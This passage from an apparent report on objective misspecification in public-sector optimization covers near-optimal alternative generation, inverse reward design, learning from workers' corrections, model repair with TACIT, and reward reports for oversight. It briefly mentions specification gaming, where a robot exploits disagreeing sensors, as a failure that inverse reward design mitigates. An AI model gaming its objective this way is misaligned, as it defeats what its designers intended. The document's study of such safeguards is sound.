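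An organization can choose to do more than the Act requires. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) presents a free set of tasks designed around the Act. In the first, teams examine the problem critically and justify using AI. The toolkit also produces a written record, so an outsider could later see the reasons a team gave at the start. But its designers intended it as an aid to reflection and do not force users to adopt their approach. A welfare office could still complete the assessment the Act requires, and describe every risk to the applicants it scores, without asking whether it should be looking for people who are entitled to benefits and have never applied.

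## How can a system limit the harm of a framing that is still wrong?

Checks made in advance will miss some framing errors, so agencies will sometimes run software with the wrong objective. Engineers can limit the harm by having the software offer several plans, treat its objective as uncertain, or learn from people who correct it. The agency can also monitor what the objective leaves out. These methods work best when somebody involved knows something the designers missed, and are much weaker when everyone consulted got the goal wrong.

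### Offering several good plans

Planning models often have many solutions that score almost equally well but would differ greatly in practice. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that the best plan may not be among a model's top solutions, because models leave out important parts of public planning. The best plan may be inferior in the model, meaning that another plan does at least as well on every objective the model includes and better on at least one.

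Brill and others therefore proposed using models to generate alternatives. The software first finds the lowest possible cost, C. It then turns cost into a constraint, with a little slack, and searches for a plan that differs as much as possible from the first. In the method of Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, the new problem is roughly

minimize Σ xₖ over the options k that the first plan used, subject to cost ≤ (1 + s) × C

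where xₖ is how much the plan uses option k and s is the slack, for example 0.03. All the original constraints still apply. Other versions find the least and the most that a plan could use each option without exceeding the slack.

Suppose a county sends 300 tonnes of rubbish a day to three sites, each with room for 200 tonnes. Disposal costs £99 a tonne at site A, £102 at site B and £105 at site C. The lorries to site A, each carrying 10 tonnes, pass a primary school, but the model counts only cost. With 3 per cent slack, the software could find these plans:

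| Plan | Tonnes to A, B, C | Daily cost | Lorries past the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 200, 100, 0 | £30,000 | 20 |
| Most use of site C | 100, 0, 200 | £30,900 | 10 |
| Least use of site A | 0, 200, 100 | £30,900 | 0 |

The software would not produce the last column, so an official who knows the road would have to notice that the third plan keeps every lorry away from the school for 3 per cent more. The choice of slack also matters, because at 2 per cent every plan sends at least 50 tonnes to site A, and at least five lorries a day still pass the school.

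Accepting slightly less than the maximum score on the objective can bring a large gain, because full optimization tends to push whatever the objective omits to its minimum. In the transit example, an agency that accepts 3 per cent less than the maximum score on speed and safety, and spends the savings on comfort, raises the true value to passengers from 4.24 to 4.84. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) constructs a more extreme case, in which giving up 1 per cent of the objective makes a neglected quantity 100 times as large. The paper also notes that when several plans tie for best, the solver returns one arbitrarily, which may be the worst of them for a concern outside the model.

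Energy researchers now use the method widely in models that choose which wind farms, power stations and cables to build at the lowest total cost. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) explains that a set of plans helps to identify "must-haves", the investments that appear in every near-optimal plan, and "must-avoids", which appear in none. According to *G-ORACLE* (2026), other researchers have used near-optimal plans to show where low cost conflicts with fairness between regions.

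The search can miss a whole class of good plans. *ORACLE* (2025) reports that the usual methods rarely guarantee that their plans cover the full range of possibilities. It proposes a method that closes in on the complete set of near-optimal plans from inside and outside. The method works only for convex models, so it can't handle yes-or-no choices such as whether to open a fire station.

People can also have too many plans to judge. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) studied how Ruhr University Bochum could decarbonize its campus. They interviewed eleven people from different parts of the institution about their objectives and used the answers to steer a search that generated 691 plans. They then scored every plan by each person's preferences, which showed where people agreed and which options they could all accept. Scoring makes 691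 plans manageable, but it also directs attention to the objectives people named in the interviews. If nobody mentioned noise, for example, the scores would not reflect how quiet a plan is.

*Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (2025) describes a different approach, in which people pick the designs they like from a first batch and the software generates more like them. This might capture preferences that people cannot put into words, but Bergup and colleagues point out that the study involved no real stakeholders.

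A list of plans can expose a shared mistake if someone recognizes a better plan on seeing it, even without having thought of the reason beforehand. But every plan on the list comes from the same model, with the same data and the same permitted actions. If avoiding a harm costs 10 per cent more, a list limited to plans within 3 per cent of the lowest cost will not include a plan that avoids it. The US Air Force could not have found the option of keeping its bombers at home in a list of overseas bases, however varied.

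### Treating the objective as evidence

Marklund and colleagues' result about catastrophe assumes a system that maximizes its stated objective, even though that objective only approximates what the designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the system should instead infer from the stated objective what the designers probably meant. Its main example is a robot that is meant to reach a target quickly and to favor dirt paths over grass. The designer writes an objective with a weight for each kind of terrain and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. After release, the robot comes across lava, which the designer never considered.

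The method considers many candidates for the true weights and calculates how probable each one is, given the stated weights and the test maps:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

w is a candidate for the true weights, w̃ is the stated weights and M is the test environment. P(w) is how plausible the candidate seemed beforehand. φ is the average amount of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the stated weights in the tests, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were correct. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Z(w) sums the same kind of exponential over all the objectives the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just by giving every behaviour a high score.

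A candidate objective is probable if the designer's objective produced behaviour that scores well under the candidate in the situations the designer tested. The test maps contained no lava, so candidates that penalize lava, ignore it or reward it fit the tests equally well. The robot is therefore as uncertain about lava as it was before it received an objective.

The robot plans for the worst case. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot can cross the lava in five steps or go around it in nine. Going around always scores −9. Crossing scores −5 if lava is harmless, −15 if lava subtracts 10 points, and +5 if lava adds 10 points. The worst result for crossing is lower than −9, so the robot goes around.

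In simulations where lava covered about 5 per cent of the map, robots using this method crossed it less often than robots that took the stated objective literally. The method also helped with a form of specification gaming in which two sensors that had agreed during testing began to disagree. The robot then headed for a target that both sensors recognized. The method did worse when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like a target.

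Hospital rostering software could apply the same idea. If its designers tested it only in ordinary weeks, their objective contains little information about an epidemic. In an epidemic, the software could then keep to shift patterns like those in the tests, or ask a manager, instead of giving a nurse ten night shifts in a row because no rule forbids it. However, rostering a hospital is very different from moving a robot on a grid, and the software would need a reliable way to recognize an unusual week.

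Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They also acknowledge that the candidate objectives must include one close to the true objective, and that the method assumes designers make random errors rather than systematic ones. They suggest having the system query the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea with queries in which the designer compares possible objectives.

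Inverse reward design assumes that the designers' objective worked well in their tests. It would therefore not correct most of the framing errors in health care and transport, because they did harm in familiar situations. For example, the hospital that used predicted cost to choose patients was wrong about the kinds of patient it already had. Inverse reward design would have treated the choice of cost as evidence that the hospital wanted to help the patients a cost model selects. Greater trust in the designers would have made this wrong conclusion more certain.

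### Learning from experienced drivers

Workers' choices reveal some of the knowledge missing from an objective. Amazon's software proposes a route for each delivery van, but drivers often change it because they know where they can park, which roads are difficult and which stops go well together. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest to learn from these changes. Amazon (2021) told contestants that theoretical length, duration and cost do not fully define a route's quality. According to *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), contestants received 6,112 past routes and had to predict the order of stops on another 3,072 that experienced drivers had completed.

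The winners described their method in Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. They calculated the fastest route for 1,107 of the best training examples. The drivers' routes took 12.9 per cent longer on average, or 3 hours 24 minutes of travel instead of 3 hours 1 minute. The winners took the extra 23 minutes as evidence that the fastest-route calculation was missing constraints, whereas a manager who cared only about travel time would see them as wasted.

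*Just Passing Through* describes the winning entry in a contest to match drivers' routes. The team kept travel time as the objective and added rules that it found in past routes. Drivers usually finished all the stops in one small zone before moving to the next, and often visited the zones in a similar order each time. The contest scored routes by their difference from the driver's, with 0 for a perfect match. On the training examples, a random order scored 0.915 and the fastest route scored 0.070. Requiring the route to finish each zone before starting the next lowered the score to 0.049 and added only 3.5 per cent to the travel time. With further rules, the team won with a score of 0.0248 on the hidden routes.

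A route that closely matches a driver's is not necessarily good. The drivers started from Amazon's computed routes, which the contestants never saw, so imitating the drivers partly reproduces the old software's routes. Amazon also chose which routes counted as good, based on drivers' experience, customer satisfaction and productivity.

Software that imitates drivers can also copy their failures, such as late deliveries. By the winners' calculations, the drivers missed 647 delivery windows on the 1,107 routes, nearly as many as computed routes that ignored the windows would have missed. Adding the windows to the winners' best set of rules made the resulting routes less similar to the drivers'.

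### When workers change the plan

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of software that used workers' corrections. At warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm chose the box and the arrangement of items for each package, aiming to fill boxes tightly. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they found the instructions too hard to carry out or preferred not to follow them.

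The researchers built an algorithm that predicted when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. This experiment is stronger evidence than the Amazon contest because it measured what happened when the company used the software.

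The experiment also shows why software should not copy every correction, since departures from the old instructions made packing slower overall. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment in which shop managers put off orders when the system recommended ordering and rushed to order when it did not, possibly because of behavioural biases. The record of a correction can also leave out the reason for it. A driver may leave a district until last because parking is difficult there, or because of prejudice against the people who live there, and the recorded route will look the same.

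### Repairing the model from corrections

Inferring the right rule from a correction is difficult even when the correction is sound. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, illustrate this with a manufacturer that makes x motors and assembles y machines. Each machine needs one motor, but the model omits that rule:

maximize 2x + 5y, subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4

The software recommends three machines and no motors, and a planner corrects this to two of each. The missing rule is that there must be at least as many motors as machines, but a limit of two machines would explain the correction equally well. If both capacity limits doubled, the true rule would allow four machines, while the false one would still allow only two.

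TACIT is a system that combines optimization with a language model to find the more sensible explanation. It starts with pairs of plans, one from the software and one that a user preferred, and looks for changes to the model in two ways:

- Optimization finds a formula that all the preferred plans satisfy and some of the software's plans violate. The language model then tidies it into a rule that makes sense, for example by rounding 0.98 to 1, and extends it to similar cases.
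- The language model suggests what might be missing, such as a penalty for long routes, and optimization works out the numbers.

The system also adjusts the objective. It keeps a change if the new model does better at ranking the preferred plans above the original ones.

The researchers tested TACIT on 38 faulty models from nine kinds of problem. Each run learned from 128 examples and was then tested on 256 new ones. They counted a repair as successful if the new model's plan was feasible and within 1 per cent of the best possible value in all 256. With the strongest language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least one of five runs succeeded for 30 of the 38 faulty models, compared with 23 when the language model was used without TACIT. On average, 64 per cent of runs succeeded. An agency would not have the correct model to compare against, so it would need its own way to tell a good repair from a bad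 one.

The users in these tests were simulated. The researchers produced these users' preferred plans by solving the correct model, so the corrections always served the right goal. When they allowed the preferred plans to be up to 5 per cent worse than the best, the success rate fell by about 5 percentage points. This tested how TACIT handles imperfect decisions, but not a mistaken goal. If every bus planner corrected routes to use fewer buses, TACIT would learn to do the same, however long the children's journeys became.

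Corrections may reveal little about a wrong framing. At the hospital that predicted cost, doctors corrected little of the disparity when they chose whom to enrol, so software that learned from their choices would have had little evidence against predicting cost.

TACIT at least expresses what it learns as rules that people can read. If a delivery model learned a rule against visiting one district after dark, a manager could see the rule and ask drivers about it. The same pattern would be much harder to find in a system that only imitated the drivers' routes.

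### Monitoring what the objective leaves out

An agency can also write down what its system optimizes and keep checking whether that still makes sense. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a document for this purpose that designers would complete in advance. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a record that designers keep updating while people use the system, because the system may change the world around it. The report's six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the people and institutions the system affects, technical choices, evaluation and maintenance.

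Three of its entries are especially relevant to framing errors. "Oversight metrics" are quantities that the objective omits but staff should still monitor, with an explanation of why the objective omits them. "Update triggers" are events that require a review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. The changelog records what the organization changed and why. For a school bus plan, the main entries might look like this:

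| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Use as few buses as possible |
| Oversight metrics | Late arrivals, longest rides, total mileage, drivers' hours |
| Reason for leaving them out | No agreement on how to weigh a late child against the cost of a bus |
| Trigger for a review | More than 5 per cent of arrivals late in a week, or a request from the parents' council |
| Condition for stopping | More than 20 per cent of arrivals late on two consecutive days |

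Gilbert and colleagues prepared a fuller example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, after corresponding with its designers. It includes questions such as which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, and who can veto its operation. Wiener raised both concerns in 1960. The examples show that designers can describe a system this way, but they do not measure whether doing so prevents harm.

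A stopping condition is useful only if the agency has a workable plan to switch to. Louisville's buses would have crossed both thresholds in the table almost immediately, but the district had too few drivers to go back to its old plan. It would have needed to try the new routes at a few schools first, or prepare another plan that it had enough drivers to run.

Monitoring also needs someone with a duty to act on the results. The UK liver scheme's monitoring committee raised concerns about cancer patients long before anyone re-estimated the models. A rule requiring action within a set time after such concerns are raised might have shortened that delay.

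Of these methods, monitoring has the best chance of exposing a goal that everyone consulted got wrong, because it can bring in evidence that does not depend on the objective or on the people who chose it. A hospital that regularly compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores would have found the problem with predicted cost, even if every manager and doctor had approved of the target. But someone would still have had to include that comparison in the monitoring. Outsiders can help if they have the right to add a measure or demand a review. The official review of the liver score came out about ten years after a patient group first objected to the five-year limit. A right to demand a review could have forced the health service to look at longer-term survival much sooner, though it would not have proved the group correct.
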